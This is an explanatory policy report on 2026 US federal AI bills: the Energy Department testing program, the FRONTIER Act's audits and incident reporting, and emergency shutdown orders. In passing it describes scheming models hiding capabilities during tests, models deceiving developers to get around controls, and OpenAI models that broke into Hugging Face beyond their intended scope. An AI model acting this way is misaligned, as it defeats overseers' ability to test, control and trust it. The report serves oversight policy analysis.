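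Dean Ball, a senior fellow at the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, called the bill "a federally mandated veto point on the future of AI", as quoted by Reason. The department could use the bill's two duties to get something close to a veto, though the bill doesn't grant one. The bill doesn't define "participate", so the department might insist that a developer hasn't participated until testing is finished, and there is no deadline for finishing. The Secretary could also request a huge amount of training data just before a planned release. The request would have to be necessary for the program, but the bill has no procedure for appealing it. A developer could sue, but would meanwhile have to delay the release or risk the fine. An administration that disliked a company could hold up its model this way without finding the model dangerous.

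This is also the strongest support for the earlier criticism that the program is regulation in practice. Chemical Facility Security News adds that the bill would not prohibit the department from going further and regulating developers. This argument is weaker, because federal agencies generally need authority from Congress to issue binding rules, and the lack of a prohibition doesn't give them that authority.

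The ban would also not cover internal use, because the bill, like S. 5616, defines "deploy" as releasing a system, selling it or otherwise providing access to it outside the developer's custody. The company might still have to answer the Secretary's requests about a model it uses only internally, though its lawyers could argue that such a model isn't "for use in interstate or foreign commerce" and so falls outside the bill entirely.

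The wording creates a second problem for models used over the internet. Their weights stay on the company's servers, so a lawyer could argue that the system never leaves the developer's custody, which would exempt most commercial chatbots. A court would probably reject this argument, because the definition covers providing access as well as selling or releasing a system. Even so, Congress could easily remove the doubt by referring to access by anyone outside the company.

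### How large is the fine?

A developer that fails to participate, withholds requested materials or deploys a system while out of compliance would owe at least $1 million for each day of the violation. Suppose a company trains a model with 3 × 10^26 operations, three times the threshold, and releases it. The Secretary asks for the weights on the day of release, and the company withholds them for 30 days. The minimum fine is

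30 days × $1 million per day = $30 million.

A company that withheld a model's weights and kept the model available while out of compliance would arguably have committed two violations. The bill doesn't make clear whether the fines would be added together. If a court counted the violations separately, the minimum total fine would be $60 million.

A month's fine of $30 million is not much for a large developer. *OpenAI's annual recurring revenue nears $70B* (2026), an Axios report, relies on unnamed sources, and its figure is unconfirmed. If it is right, OpenAI takes in about $192 million a day, and the month's fine would equal less than four hours of revenue. OpenAI's chief financial officer gave a figure of more than $20 billion for 2025, according to Sherwood News. At $20 billion a year, the company would take in $30 million in about 13 hours.

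Biometric Update judged the fine high enough to hurt the largest companies and keep them from treating it as a cost of doing business. The minimum alone probably wouldn't do that. But the bill sets no maximum, so a court could impose much more, and a company that openly broke federal law would have other problems, such as with its government customers. A startup with $10 million in the bank would run out of money in ten days at the minimum fine if it misjudged whether its modification of an open model was substantial.

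The bill doesn't specify whether the fine is civil or criminal, who would seek it or how a developer could contest it. It also doesn't expressly authorize the department to ask a court to take a model offline.

### What would the department test for?

The program would collect data on how likely each model is to cause an "adverse AI incident". The bill counts six things as incidents:

- a loss-of-control scenario
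- a risk that a foreign adversary, a terrorist organization or another adversary of the US government will weaponize the system
- a threat to the safety or reliability of critical infrastructure
- a "significant erosion of civil liberties, economic competition, and healthy labor markets"
- scheming behavior
- an attempt to carry out any of these

The department would have to offer standardized and classified tests. Its red teams, experts who attack a system to find its weaknesses, would need skills comparable to those of sophisticated criminals or spies. Their methods would have to match or exceed the jailbreaks (tricks that get a model to ignore its safeguards) expected in the real world. Where feasible, the department would also arrange blind evaluations and assessments by independent outsiders.

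The bill defines a loss-of-control scenario as one in which an AI system acts against its instructions or programming, breaks its operators' rules, changes its safety constraints without authorization, goes beyond its intended scope, pursues unintended goals, subverts oversight or shutdown, or otherwise behaves unpredictably in a way that harms humanity. Only the last criterion requires harm, so the definition, read literally, covers a chatbot that writes 120 words when its operator asked for 100.

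S. 2938 uses the definition only to guide data collection, so its breadth matters less than it would in a bill that penalized incidents. It could still make the data hard to use. If testers counted every ignored instruction, every model would appear to lose control constantly. The department would need its own severity scale to distinguish these cases from a model that disables its monitoring. A later law that used the definition to restrict releases would need to narrow it.

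Scheming behavior means that a system deceives the people who design or operate it, for example by hiding its true capabilities and objectives or by trying to subvert oversight or shutdown. This is a particular problem for testing, because a model that hides an ability during a test can get a reassuring result. Access to the weights could help, because it lets testers retrain the model to bring out hidden abilities and examine its internal workings. Neither is usually possible through an ordinary chat interface.

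The labor-market item seems ill-suited to laboratory testing. A red team can check whether a model helps someone attack a power grid, but not how many people employers will lay off after buying the model. The department could test how well a model performs particular jobs, but economists would have to estimate how many layoffs would follow. Still, jobs are central to Hawley's case for the bill, and he wrote on X that Congress shouldn't let American jobs "take a back seat to AI", according to Reason.

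More seriously, the bill would not require developers to report incidents. The OpenAI models that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 went well beyond their intended scope, so the break-in would count as a loss-of-control scenario under the bill. Yet OpenAI would have had to tell the department about it only if the Secretary had asked for the relevant information. Daniel Ho of Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI, whom Biometric Update cites, has argued that testing before release is important but insufficient, and that the government should combine it with reports of problems after release. Under S. 2938, the department would update Congress every year without regularly receiving such reports.

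### What does "potential nationalization" mean?

The program would also help Congress judge whether AI systems could become "artificial superintelligence". Under the bill's definition, a system must have all three of the following characteristics, or be easy to modify so that it has them:

1. It can work autonomously and effectively for long stretches in open-ended environments, in pursuit of broad objectives.
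2. It can match or exceed human cognitive performance across most domains or tasks.
3. It could potentially modify its own functions in ways that could plausibly get around human control, which would pose "substantial and unprecedented risks to humanity".

The second condition requires only that a system match humans, which is less than many people would expect from the word "superintelligence". The third narrows the definition by excluding a system that outperforms people at everything but cannot change itself, unless someone could easily add that ability.

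The program would have to develop options for oversight, "including potential nationalization or other strategic measures", to prevent or manage superintelligence if it seems likely to arise. Nationalization means the government takes ownership of a company or its technology. The department would only write up options, so Reason's *Democrats and Republicans Both Want To Regulate AI* (2026) is wrong to say that it "would be allowed to nationalize the technology" if it found adverse events probable enough. The clause also concerns superintelligence, not every kind of adverse incident. Congress would still have to pass a law before the department could take anything over, and the Constitution would require the government to compensate the owners fairly. When President Truman seized steel mills in 1952 without authorization from Congress, the Supreme Court ruled against him.

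The phrase could still affect companies. Investors might hesitate to fund a developer if a federal department had an official plan for taking it over, even if Congress never adopted it. Reason makes a version of this argument, warning that fewer people would want to advance the technology. MIRI, by contrast, sees the clause as a sign that the sponsors take superintelligence seriously. If such a system did threaten to escape human control, it would help if Congress had already considered public ownership. But ownership alone wouldn't make the system controllable, so the department would also have to explain how the government would run it more safely than the company could.

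### What happens after the tests?

The bill has no separate effective date, so its duties would apply as soon as it became law.

| Time after enactment | What happens |
|---|---|
| Immediately | The duties, the deployment ban and the fine take effect |
| 90 days | Deadline for the Secretary to establish the program |
| 360 days | Deadline for the Secretary to send Congress a plan for permanent oversight |
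| At least once a year | The Secretary updates the plan |
| 7 years | The program ends unless Congress renews it |

For up to the first 90 days of this schedule, developers would have to participate in a program that doesn't exist yet. Read strictly, the bill would block all new releases of covered models until the department was ready. The program would end after seven years, but the bill doesn't repeal the ban on deploying without participating. A court would probably excuse developers in both situations because they couldn't join a nonexistent program, but a company planning a release wouldn't want to depend on that. A sentence or two in the bill could settle both questions.

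The 360-day plan may be the most important part of the bill. In it, the Secretary would have to summarize the test results and recommend standards, certification procedures, licensing requirements and oversight structures. The Secretary would also propose automated, continuous monitoring of AI hardware and cloud computing, ways to keep the rules current as algorithms become more efficient, and any new agency or funding that permanent oversight needed.

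Under the bill, the plan "shall" recommend licensing requirements informed by the tests, which is stronger than MIRI's description of licensing as something the plan can include. The Secretary could presumably propose very light requirements, but the bill doesn't expressly allow the Secretary to conclude that no license is necessary. This gives some support to the prediction in Chemical Facility Security News that the program would grow into open regulation. The sponsors describe their bill as a way to gather evidence before Congress decides on rules, but they already require the plan to recommend licensing, which they favored in 2023.

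Congress would be free to ignore the plan, and the first version would be based on little evidence. If the program opened on its last permitted day, the department would have 270 days to test models, analyze the results and write the recommendations. MIRI also wants the plan to explain how the United States could make sure that other countries aren't developing superintelligence, most likely through international agreements. The bill doesn't require the plan to cover this.

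### Why the Energy Department?

The practical case for choosing the Energy Department, according to Biometric Update, is that it runs some of the world's most capable supercomputers and has long experience with national security research. Its laboratories also design and maintain nuclear weapons, so it has staff who can judge whether a model's answer about a weapon is dangerous, and classified facilities where they can legally discuss it. A testing agency without such facilities would struggle with that work. Choosing the department also avoids creating a new regulator. In March 2026, the White House urged Congress to rely on existing agencies rather than create new federal rulemaking bodies for AI, according to Latham & Watkins' *Trump Administration Takes Major Steps Toward Comprehensive Federal AI Regulation* (2026).

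The main objection is that another part of the government already tests these models. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology, evaluates them under voluntary agreements with companies. The Foundation for American Innovation's *The TRUMP AMERICA AI Act Is a Disaster* (2026) criticizes a later draft bill with the same program. It calls CAISI a far more natural home for the testing because CAISI already has relationships with developers and the national laboratories. It also argues for voluntary testing and compares mandatory disclosure before release to a Food and Drug Administration for AI. The choice of agency is separate from whether testing is mandatory, because Congress could require testing at CAISI or let the Energy Department test only the models whose developers volunteer.

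The think tank also worries that giving the Energy Department a copy of every frontier model would create a very attractive target for theft. A model's weights can represent billions of dollars of research and still fit on a thumb drive. Hackers broke into the department's systems 159 times between 2010 and 2014. Russian intelligence compromised some of the department's business networks in 2020, and in July 2025 foreign hackers breached a plant in Kansas City that makes about 80 percent of the non-nuclear parts in American nuclear weapons.

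This is a good argument against sending copies to an ordinary office network, but a weaker one against the bill as a whole. Classified systems are much better protected than business networks, and the bill doesn't specify where the department must examine the weights, so officials could inspect them on the developer's premises or in an isolated facility. A better bill would require one of these arrangements. S. 2938 sets no security standard for the material the department collects, and Chemical Facility Security News points out that it doesn't limit how the department may share that material, including under the Freedom of Information Act. That law exempts trade secrets and classified information, so a competitor couldn't get the weights just by requesting them. But the exemptions don't determine which other agencies could have a copy.

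The bill also provides no new money. The Energy Department would have to run the tests itself, with red teams as good as sophisticated attackers, and find the staff and computers within its existing budget unless Congress added funds separately. By comparison, S. 5616 would have authorized $50 million for an office that left the testing to developers. In a licensing system, a shortage of staff or computers would leave companies waiting for decisions. Under S. 2938, it would more likely produce shallow tests, because a developer that has cooperated can release its model without waiting for a result. Developers could still face delays if the department decided that participation means completing the tests.

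### Does Blackburn's omnibus draft take over the program?

Senator Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, released a discussion draft called the TRUMP AMERICA AI Act on March 18, 2026. Her office's summary, *Blackburn Releases Discussion Draft of National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2026), includes the main features of the testing program in the Hawley–Blumenthal bill. She became a cosponsor of that bill, S. 2938, the same week, as Chemical Facility Security News' *New Cosponsor Added for S 2938* (2026) reported.

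Title VI of the draft creates an Advanced Artificial Intelligence Evaluation Program at the Energy Department, the same name used in S. 2938. The *TRUMP AMERICA AI Act Section-by-Section*, from Senator Marsha Blackburn's office, says developers would have to take part and provide information on request, and could not deploy an advanced system until they had complied. The Foundation for American Innovation reports that, as under S. 2938, the department would have 90 days and no additional money, and could request code, training data and weights. The draft also directs the department to study nationalizing AI companies.

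The surrounding draft bill would fill some of the gaps in S. 2938. Foreign developers would have to name a registered agent in the United States to accept legal papers before deploying a product here. Certain companies would report layoffs and other job effects of AI to the Labor Department every quarter, which would provide far more information about the labor market than red-team testing could. The draft would also give CAISI, the standards agency's voluntary testing body, a permanent basis in law. The government would then have both CAISI and a mandatory testing body at the Energy Department, and the Foundation for American Innovation objects that the draft never explains why it needs both.

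A senator who supported the testing program might still oppose the omnibus because of its other provisions. The 291-page draft would repeal Section 230, declare that training AI on copyrighted work without permission is not fair use, and require audits for political bias. Blackburn had not formally introduced the draft by March 26, 2026, according to Latham & Watkins.

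## How would the FRONTIER Act use independent auditors?

The FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925, would license private organizations to judge the safeguards of the largest AI companies and report to the Commerce Department, whereas the Hawley–Blumenthal bill would put the federal government in charge of testing models. A bad report would not automatically take a model off the market, because only the Secretary of Commerce could halt a model, by emergency order. The bill also doesn't clearly require the company to fix the problem.

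### From the Great American AI Act to H.R. 9925

Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, started with a much bigger proposal, the Great American AI Act. They released a discussion draft on June 4, 2026, to collect comments before introducing a bill, according to the Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan release a discussion draft of the Great American AI Act* (2026). The 269-page draft also covered the workforce, cybersecurity and research, as DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) reported. Its part on frontier AI already included disclosure duties, an outside audit and a ban on retaliating against whistleblowers.

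The House Democratic Commission on AI opposed the draft within hours, and its co-chairs said the draft "cannot serve as the basis for productive dialogue", according to *Unpacking the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (Hendrix, 2026).

The bill that followed is much narrower than the draft. It keeps the audits and disclosure duties but drops the workforce and research titles and the protection for whistleblowers. Obernolte and Trahan introduced it on July 23, and LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) lists the same four cosponsors who had backed the draft, two from each party. Crowell & Moring dates Obernolte's bill to June, but he had released only the draft by then.

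### Three tiers of developer

Anyone who trains, or starts to train, a model with more than 10^26 operations is a frontier developer. The House of Representatives text of July 22 adds two higher tiers based on financial tests, which cover the previous 36 months and include the company's affiliates. Developers in each tier also have the duties of the tiers below it.

| Tier | Financial test | Main duties |
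|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | None | Publish a report on each new model; report safety incidents |
| Large frontier developer | More than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI development spending | Publish and follow a risk plan; register; hire a compliance auditor every year |
| Very large frontier developer | More than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI development spending | Retain a licensed independent verification organization |

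A company enters the tier only if it meets both parts of the test. OpenAI, whose annualized revenue passed $20 billion in 2025, would clear the higher revenue figure. But a laboratory that is funded by investors and sells nothing would never count as large, even if it spent $20 billion on training, so it could use a frontier model internally without a risk plan or an auditor. The June draft had a similar gap, because it applied its main duties to companies with at least $500 million in annual revenue, according to Hendrix.

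The registration duty is much weaker than a licensing requirement. A large developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model unless it has filed a statement listing its owners, addresses and contacts and paid a fee. But the bill gives the department no express power to refuse a properly completed statement. The penalty for not filing is $10,000 a day.

### What developers would publish and report

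A large developer's risk plan, or "frontier AI framework", would have to set out which capabilities the company considers dangerous, how it tests for them and how it uses the results to decide whether to release a model or use it internally. The plan would also have to cover how the company secures model weights and responds to incidents. The Commerce Department would set minimum requirements for these plans.

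Several AI companies already publish plans like this voluntarily. Under the bill, a large developer that broke its plan would also break federal law and could owe up to $1 million a day for each violation. But a developer about to exceed one of its own limits could raise the limit first, because the bill gives developers 30 days after a significant change to publish a justification. The federal minimum requirements would restrict such changes, though nobody will know how much until the department writes them.

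All frontier developers would have to publish a report on each new or substantially modified model by the time they release it, similar to the model cards many developers already publish. The report would list the model's intended uses and restrictions, and the results of any assessments of catastrophic risk under the developer's plan. A developer in the lowest tier wouldn't need a plan, so it might have no results to publish. Developers could black out trade secrets and security details if they gave a reason and sent the department the full version.

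The bill also has a duty missing from S. 2938, which is to report incidents without waiting for the government to ask. A developer would have 72 hours to report a "critical safety incident" once it had good reason to believe that one had happened. If the incident posed an imminent risk of death or serious injury, it would have to tell law enforcement within 24 hours. Four kinds of event count:

- someone gets into, alters or steals a frontier model's weights without authorization
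- a catastrophic risk materializes and causes harm
- the developer loses control of a model
- a model deceives its developer to get around controls, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk

The last item excludes deception during a test designed to provoke it. *Congress Moves at Tech Pace*, a commentary by a non-lawyer, notes that three of the four items require no harm. It interprets "loss of control" as covering any model that breaks out of its test environment. The bill doesn't define the phrase, but this is a natural reading. Under that reading, OpenAI would have had to report the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face within three days of realizing that its models were responsible.

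Large developers would also send the department a summary of the catastrophic risks from internal use of their models, normally every three months. Most of this information would stay confidential. Congress and the president would get an annual report with anonymous totals, starting by January 1, 2028.

### Two audits with different questions

In the annual compliance audit, an auditor checks whether a large developer has followed its plan. The auditor doesn't need a government license but must have relevant experience, and neither side may have a financial interest in the other. The developer may pay the auditor as long as the payment doesn't depend on the result. The auditor writes a report that describes any significant departures from the plan and assesses the developer's internal controls, and the developer publishes a redacted copy.

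A company with a weak plan could pass this audit every year by keeping its weak promises. For the very large developers, the bill therefore adds an assessment of whether the plan and the safeguards are good enough. It would work as follows:

1. A new official, the Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, writes licensing rules within 180 days of enactment. Applicants submit their proposed tests, their staff's qualifications and their procedure for recommending fixes. To grant a license, the under secretary must find that the applicant is independent of the AI industry and that every element of its plan is adequate.
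2. The developer retains one of the licensed organizations. It has a year from the date when the under secretary first licenses an organization with room for a client, or 90 days from entering the top tier if that is later.
3. The organization gets access to unredacted records, systems and staff. The developer may impose reasonable security rules, but the organization must describe any significant limits on its access in its report.
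4. The organization assesses the company's safeguards, including those for models that the company uses only internally.
5. At least every six months, it sends a report to the under secretary and the developer simultaneously. It must also send a supplement within seven days of concluding that one of its earlier favorable findings no longer holds.
6. The developer publishes a summary and a redacted copy within 30 days.

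Because the company and the government receive the report at the same time, the company can't negotiate over the finished report before the government sees it. The company could still argue with the organization during drafting.

The first report might not arrive until about two years after the bill became law. If the under secretary finished the rules on day 180 and licensed the first organization the same day, a developer could still wait until day 545 to hire one, and the report might take another six months. Developers could release several generations of models before then.

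### What counts as adequate?

The organization would judge whether the developer has reached "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation". The bill defines this as enough mitigation to ensure that a model's anticipated benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, considering the probability and size of both.

One way to apply this is to compare the expected benefits with the expected losses. Let B be the value of the benefits, p the chance of a catastrophe with the safeguards in place, and H the damage it would do. The safeguards are then adequate when

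B > p × H.

Suppose a model is likely to produce benefits worth $30 billion, and the catastrophe would cost $1 trillion. If the safeguards reduce the chance of catastrophe to 1 percent, the expected loss is $10 billion and the model passes. At 5 percent, the expected loss is $50 billion and it fails. These figures are illustrative. No current test could reliably distinguish a 1 percent chance from a 5 percent chance, so the organization would have to rely heavily on its own judgment.

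The standard also allows more risk for a more useful model, with no upper limit. This makes sense if the same people receive the benefits and bear the danger, but often a company's customers will get most of the value of its model, while anyone could die in a pandemic that the model helped to start. The bill doesn't specify whose benefits count or who estimates them, though the under secretary could settle some of this in the minimum requirements for assessments.

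In *The FRONTIER Act Is Congress's Best*, King defends leaving such details out of the statute, arguing that licensed organizations can adapt as models and best practices change, whereas Congress would have to amend technical standards written into law. King is a research fellow at the Foundation for American Innovation, the think tank that attacked Blackburn's omnibus draft, and he calls this bill the most promising so far for governing the risks of frontier AI. Matt Schruers, head of the Computer & Communications Industry Association, a technology trade group, wants more certainty. At a panel on December 1, he argued that lawmakers first need to define what an AI audit measures and which standards it applies, and he suggested drawing on established standards bodies (reported in Keith (2026), *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*).

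King is right that a fixed list of tests would soon be out of date. But letting each organization choose its own methods means that two of them could reach opposite conclusions about the same safeguards. Developers could then hire the more lenient organization.

### What happens after a bad finding?

Suppose a developer receives a report on March 1 that finds its safeguards against biological weapons inadequate and recommends fixes. By March 15, the developer must tell the organization in writing what it has done or intends to do. The organization has until March 22 to give a signed opinion on whether this is enough. By March 31, the developer must send the under secretary the main findings, the opinion and its risk plan.

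After that, the process mostly stops until the next report. Section 5, which governs these assessments, requires the developer to respond but doesn't expressly require it to make the recommended fixes. Elsewhere the bill directs the under secretary to write rules on "circumstances mandating corrective action or loss of license", but that clause is among the rules for licensing verification organizations, so it is unclear whether the under secretary could use it to order a developer to change anything.

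The developer would still face some pressure. Its customers and investors could read the published summary, and someone later harmed by the model could use the report as evidence that the developer knew about the problem. The under secretary could demand another assessment at any time to check whether the developer had followed the recommendations. If the organization found an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have to refer the matter to the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours for a possible emergency order.

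Critics worry that this lets the government act only late. *Congress Moves at Tech Pace* points out that the government could see a lot but act only on large events. If an organization found a model's safeguards inadequate but the danger was not yet imminent, the developer could keep selling the model while meeting every deadline. A model that seemed likely to kill 40 people would also fall below the bill's casualty threshold for catastrophic risk, so it would not qualify for an emergency order on that ground.

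The weakest part of the July bill as a safety measure is that the government would receive early warnings without clear authority to require fixes. Early warnings are valuable mainly because they leave time to fix a problem while doing so is still easy. Fathom, an organization that supports the bill and independent verification in general, calls the act a starting point for closing the widening gap between what models can do and people's ability to control them.

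### How could an auditor lose its license?

The under secretary would have to revoke a verification organization's license for any of several reasons:

- its plan is materially misleading or inaccurate
- it departs from the plan in a way that seriously impairs its work
- it is no longer independent of the AI industry
- its methods are obsolete
- it fails to meet its other obligations under the act
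- models that it verified lack acceptable protection against catastrophic risk

Under an exception to the last reason, the organization keeps its license if it identified the problem, recommended adequate fixes and can show that the failure happened because the developer didn't make them. This gives it a strong reason to report bad news, since staying quiet to please a client would put its whole business at risk. The exception might also encourage it to protect itself by recommending every conceivable fix, which would make it harder for the department to see which ones matter.

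A careless verification organization would risk little besides its license. The bill makes these organizations immune from lawsuits over catastrophes involving models they assessed, except where someone dies or suffers serious physical injury because of the organization's willful misconduct. The plaintiff would have to prove this by clear and convincing evidence, a higher standard than in most civil cases. A company that lost $2 billion in property because of a sloppy assessment could not sue the organization.

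There is a reasonable case for some immunity. A single catastrophe could bankrupt any auditor, and few would enter the business if they had to cover such losses. But the bill protects careless auditors as fully as careful ones. Congress could instead cap damages, which would leave auditors with some financial reason to be thorough.

The bill also doesn't specify what happens to a developer whose auditing organization loses its license. A very large developer must have a licensed organization, and the bill provides no grace period for finding a replacement.

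### Would the auditors be independent?

Doug Fiefia, a Republican state representative working on AI legislation in Utah, told the December panel that lawmakers there are considering how to prevent conflicts of interest when companies choose and pay their own auditors. A company that chooses its own auditor can replace one whose opinion it doesn't like. Banks similarly paid the rating agencies that judged their mortgage securities, and many of the top-rated securities collapsed in value in the 2008 financial crisis.

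The FRONTIER Act protects its more important audit less against this. It bans payments that depend on the result for the yearly compliance auditor, but Section 5 has no such rule for verification organizations. It also has no rule on who pays them, although a developer that must "retain" one would presumably pay it. The under secretary would have to write rules on conflicts of interest and on disclosing funding, and those rules could fill the gap. The bill itself also doesn't stop a developer from replacing an organization after a critical report.

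The market's small size makes this worse. Only a handful of companies are likely to be very large frontier developers, so each would matter greatly to the organizations competing for its business. An organization with three clients of equal size would lose a third of its income if one left. Losing its license may seem a remote threat by comparison, because catastrophes are rare and its leniency could go unnoticed for years.

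Congress could reduce the conflict by having the under secretary assign organizations to developers and pay the organizations from a common fund. The bill already charges large developers a fee to fund the registry, so a second fee for assessments would be a small change. Developers would still bear the cost but could no longer reward a friendly auditor. Some supporters of a private market would dislike this approach because it would give the government more control over which organizations stay in business.

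The sponsors' main safeguards are the independence test for a license and an annual report from the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programs for Congress. The office would assess how independent the organizations are and recommend changes. In *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act*, published by the Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, Obernolte argues that the act "focuses oversight on the largest developers and most advanced models" and gives developers clear rules, while Trahan says that Americans deserve confidence that companies are developing powerful models responsibly. These are good reasons to have some outside check, but they don't explain why the company should choose who performs it.

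### Are there enough auditors?

An auditing organization would need people who can test models for biological, chemical, nuclear and cyber risks and evaluate a company's internal controls. Many of the people who know frontier models best work for the companies that make them. A strict independence rule would exclude some of them, but loosening it would weaken the audits.

The bill allows organizations to subcontract parts of an assessment, so a laboratory that specializes in pathogens could test for biological risks without applying for a license or learning to audit a whole company. The subcontractor would have to follow the same rules on conflicts of interest and confidentiality, and the organization that hired it would remain responsible for the result.

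In the first years, some developers could still miss their deadlines because too few auditors were licensed. The deadline for every existing very large developer is counted from the date the under secretary licenses the first organization that can accept a client. If that organization could serve only one company and no others were licensed in the following year, the remaining developers would have nobody to hire and could face fines of up to $1 million a day. If nobody qualified for a license, the duty would never begin. The Government Accountability Office would report on the number of organizations and their capacity, but its report wouldn't change the deadlines.

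The government could also run short of experts, and an understaffed under secretary would have trouble telling a rigorous verification organization from one that merely writes well. *The FRONTIER Act Barely Creates Its Implementing Office*, a critique on the forum LessWrong, lists the under secretary's duties under the bill, which include writing several sets of rules, licensing the organizations and reviewing incident reports. The bill creates the position but authorizes no staff or general budget for it, and the fees on large developers would cover only registration. S. 5616 authorized both staff and a general budget for an office with narrower duties.

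### Which state laws would Section 9(b) override?

Section 9(b) would prevent states and cities from adopting or enforcing any law that imposes "new substantive obligations on artificial intelligence developers" for third-party audits, incident reporting or disclosures about catastrophic risk. This is ceiling preemption within those areas, so a state couldn't, for example, shorten the deadline for reporting incidents from 72 hours to 24.

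California would have difficulty arguing that duties it imposed before the act passed are not "new", because the clause also forbids states to enforce such laws. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) also names California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 as examples of the laws the clause targets. The June draft appeared to borrow from these three states' frontier laws, according to DLA Piper analysts whom Hendrix cites.

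States would keep their general laws, their laws protecting minors and their rules for government purchases of AI. They could also regulate how businesses and individuals use AI, such as through consumer protection or civil rights law, but those rules could not impose duties on developers over how they train, test or release models. State attorneys general could choose to receive federal incident reports and sue developers for federal penalties.

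The clause covers more companies than the federal duties do. It applies to anyone who builds, trains or owns an AI model, with no compute threshold. This breadth may have limited effect on disclosure and audits, because both concern catastrophic risks, which the bill defines in terms of frontier models. But the part on incident reporting refers to safety or security incidents involving any "AI model". If thieves stole the weights of a model trained with 10^25 operations, federal law wouldn't require a report, and a state law requiring one specifically from AI developers would probably be invalid.

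The June draft would have preempted state laws on AI development for three years. Fiefia criticized a three-year provision at the December panel, calling three years "a lifetime in AI". H.R. 9925 covers fewer subjects but has no end date, so this objection applies more strongly to it.

### Trahan's revision

On November 19, after Democrats won control of the next Congress, Trahan released a summary of a revised bill that would switch to floor preemption. The federal act would override weaker state laws but leave more protective ones in force, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026).

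It may be hard to tell which laws are more protective. For example, a state law that requires reports within 24 hours, but only when someone dies, would be stricter than the July bill on timing but weaker on coverage. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) raises the question of who would decide. Trahan could avoid such disputes by letting states enforce any additional duty that a company can meet while complying with federal law.

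The revision would also create an Office of AI Security and let officials order corrections. Depending on the wording, this could stop a developer from carrying on after a bad assessment, because officials could require a fix while the danger was still manageable, without first having to find that a catastrophe was imminent. The new office might also address the complaint that the under secretary would have no staff, if Congress funded it.

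*November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites a Politico report that the new version would expand incident reporting and add disclosure and audit duties on recursive self-improvement. This is when AI systems do the research that produces more capable AI systems. The July bill already covers some of this because its assessments include internal use. Specific duties would still help, since a company could use one model to build a much more capable successor long before releasing either.

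Trahan had not released the full text by November 29. Obernolte had not signed on to the changes, and Politico reported that Trahan might go ahead without him. Democrats will have enough votes to pass the revision in the House next year if they stay united, but their expected 56 seats in the Senate fall short of the 60 votes needed to end debate. Losing Obernolte's support could make the remaining Senate votes harder to get.

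### Other House proposals

On the same day as Trahan's summary, Representatives Sara Jacobs (D-California), Don Beyer (D-Virginia) and Celeste Maloy (R-Utah) released an outline for broad AI safety legislation (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026). Beyer also co-chairs the new AI Safety and Innovation Caucus, a group of more than two dozen House members from both parties that plans to help write and advance AI bills, Lau and colleagues report.

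A separate House bill of June 25, 2026 deals with reporting dangerous capabilities. Such a report could reach the government before an incident, whereas the FRONTIER Act's 72-hour deadline begins only after one. Under the FRONTIER Act, officials would learn about a new dangerous capability mainly from developers' quarterly summaries and the verification organizations' reports, which could arrive months after the developer discovered it.

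## When could the government block or shut down a model?

A developer that got a bad audit under the FRONTIER Act could keep selling its model unless the Secretary of Commerce issued an emergency order. Three other proposals from 2026 would give the government some power to stop a particular model. They differ mainly on whether the harm must already have happened and whether a judge must agree first. In June 2026 the Commerce Department also claimed such a power under existing law, and Anthropic took its two most advanced models offline for 19 days.

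| Proposal | Who decides | What they must show | Must a court agree first? | How long the order lasts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act (bill, July 2026) | Secretary of Commerce | Imminent risk of more than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion in property damage | No | 45 days, then renewable periods of up to 90 days |
| AI Kill Switch Act (bill, July 2026) | Secretary of Homeland Security | A serious incident has already occurred | No | No limit |
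| Senate negotiators' draft (September 2026) | Not settled in public | The model is unsafe, with no public definition | Apparently not, but the company could sue | Not public |
| Anthropic's draft (October 2026) | A federal judge, at the Commerce Department's request | Imminent risk on the same scale as in the FRONTIER Act | Yes | Not reported |

### The FRONTIER Act's emergency order

Section 8 of the House text would let the Secretary suspend or restrict a model's development, release or internal use. An order could be partial, for example cutting off customers that the developer hasn't vetted while letting hospitals and banks keep their access. Unless the order provided otherwise, it would cover modified versions of the model and later models trained largely on its outputs, so a developer couldn't avoid the order by slightly retraining the model and renaming it.

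The Secretary would have to find an "imminent catastrophic risk". The bill defines imminent as "present or impending" and gives no number of days. The risk must be foreseeable and material, and it must be of an incident in which the model gives someone help that isn't publicly available with a chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or cyber weapon; commits a cyberattack or a crime such as murder or theft without meaningful human oversight; or evades the control of its developer or user.

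The Secretary could act before making a full finding, by issuing a provisional order. If the Secretary served one on June 1, the timetable could run as follows:

1. June 1: The order takes effect, based on a preliminary determination. The developer normally gets notice and a chance to fix the problem first, but the Secretary can skip this if the danger is too close, and must explain why in writing.
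2. June 4: Congress must have a copy by this date.
3. June 11: This is the developer's last day to request a hearing.
4. July 11: If the developer waited until the last day, the Secretary must hold the hearing and decide by now.
5. July 16: The provisional order lapses unless the Secretary has replaced it with a final order, which requires the full written finding.
6. October 14: A final order issued on July 16 lapses unless the Secretary renews it on a fresh finding. The bill sets no limit on renewals.

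The Secretary, or an officer the Secretary picks, would run the hearing. The department would have to show that "adequate evidence" supports the order. The bill doesn't define this phrase, but federal contracting rules use it for evidence that supports a reasonable belief, which is a lower standard than "more likely than not". The Secretary would need a technical assessment only if the department had published methods for making one, which Section 8 doesn't require. Even if it had, the Secretary could issue a provisional order without an assessment.

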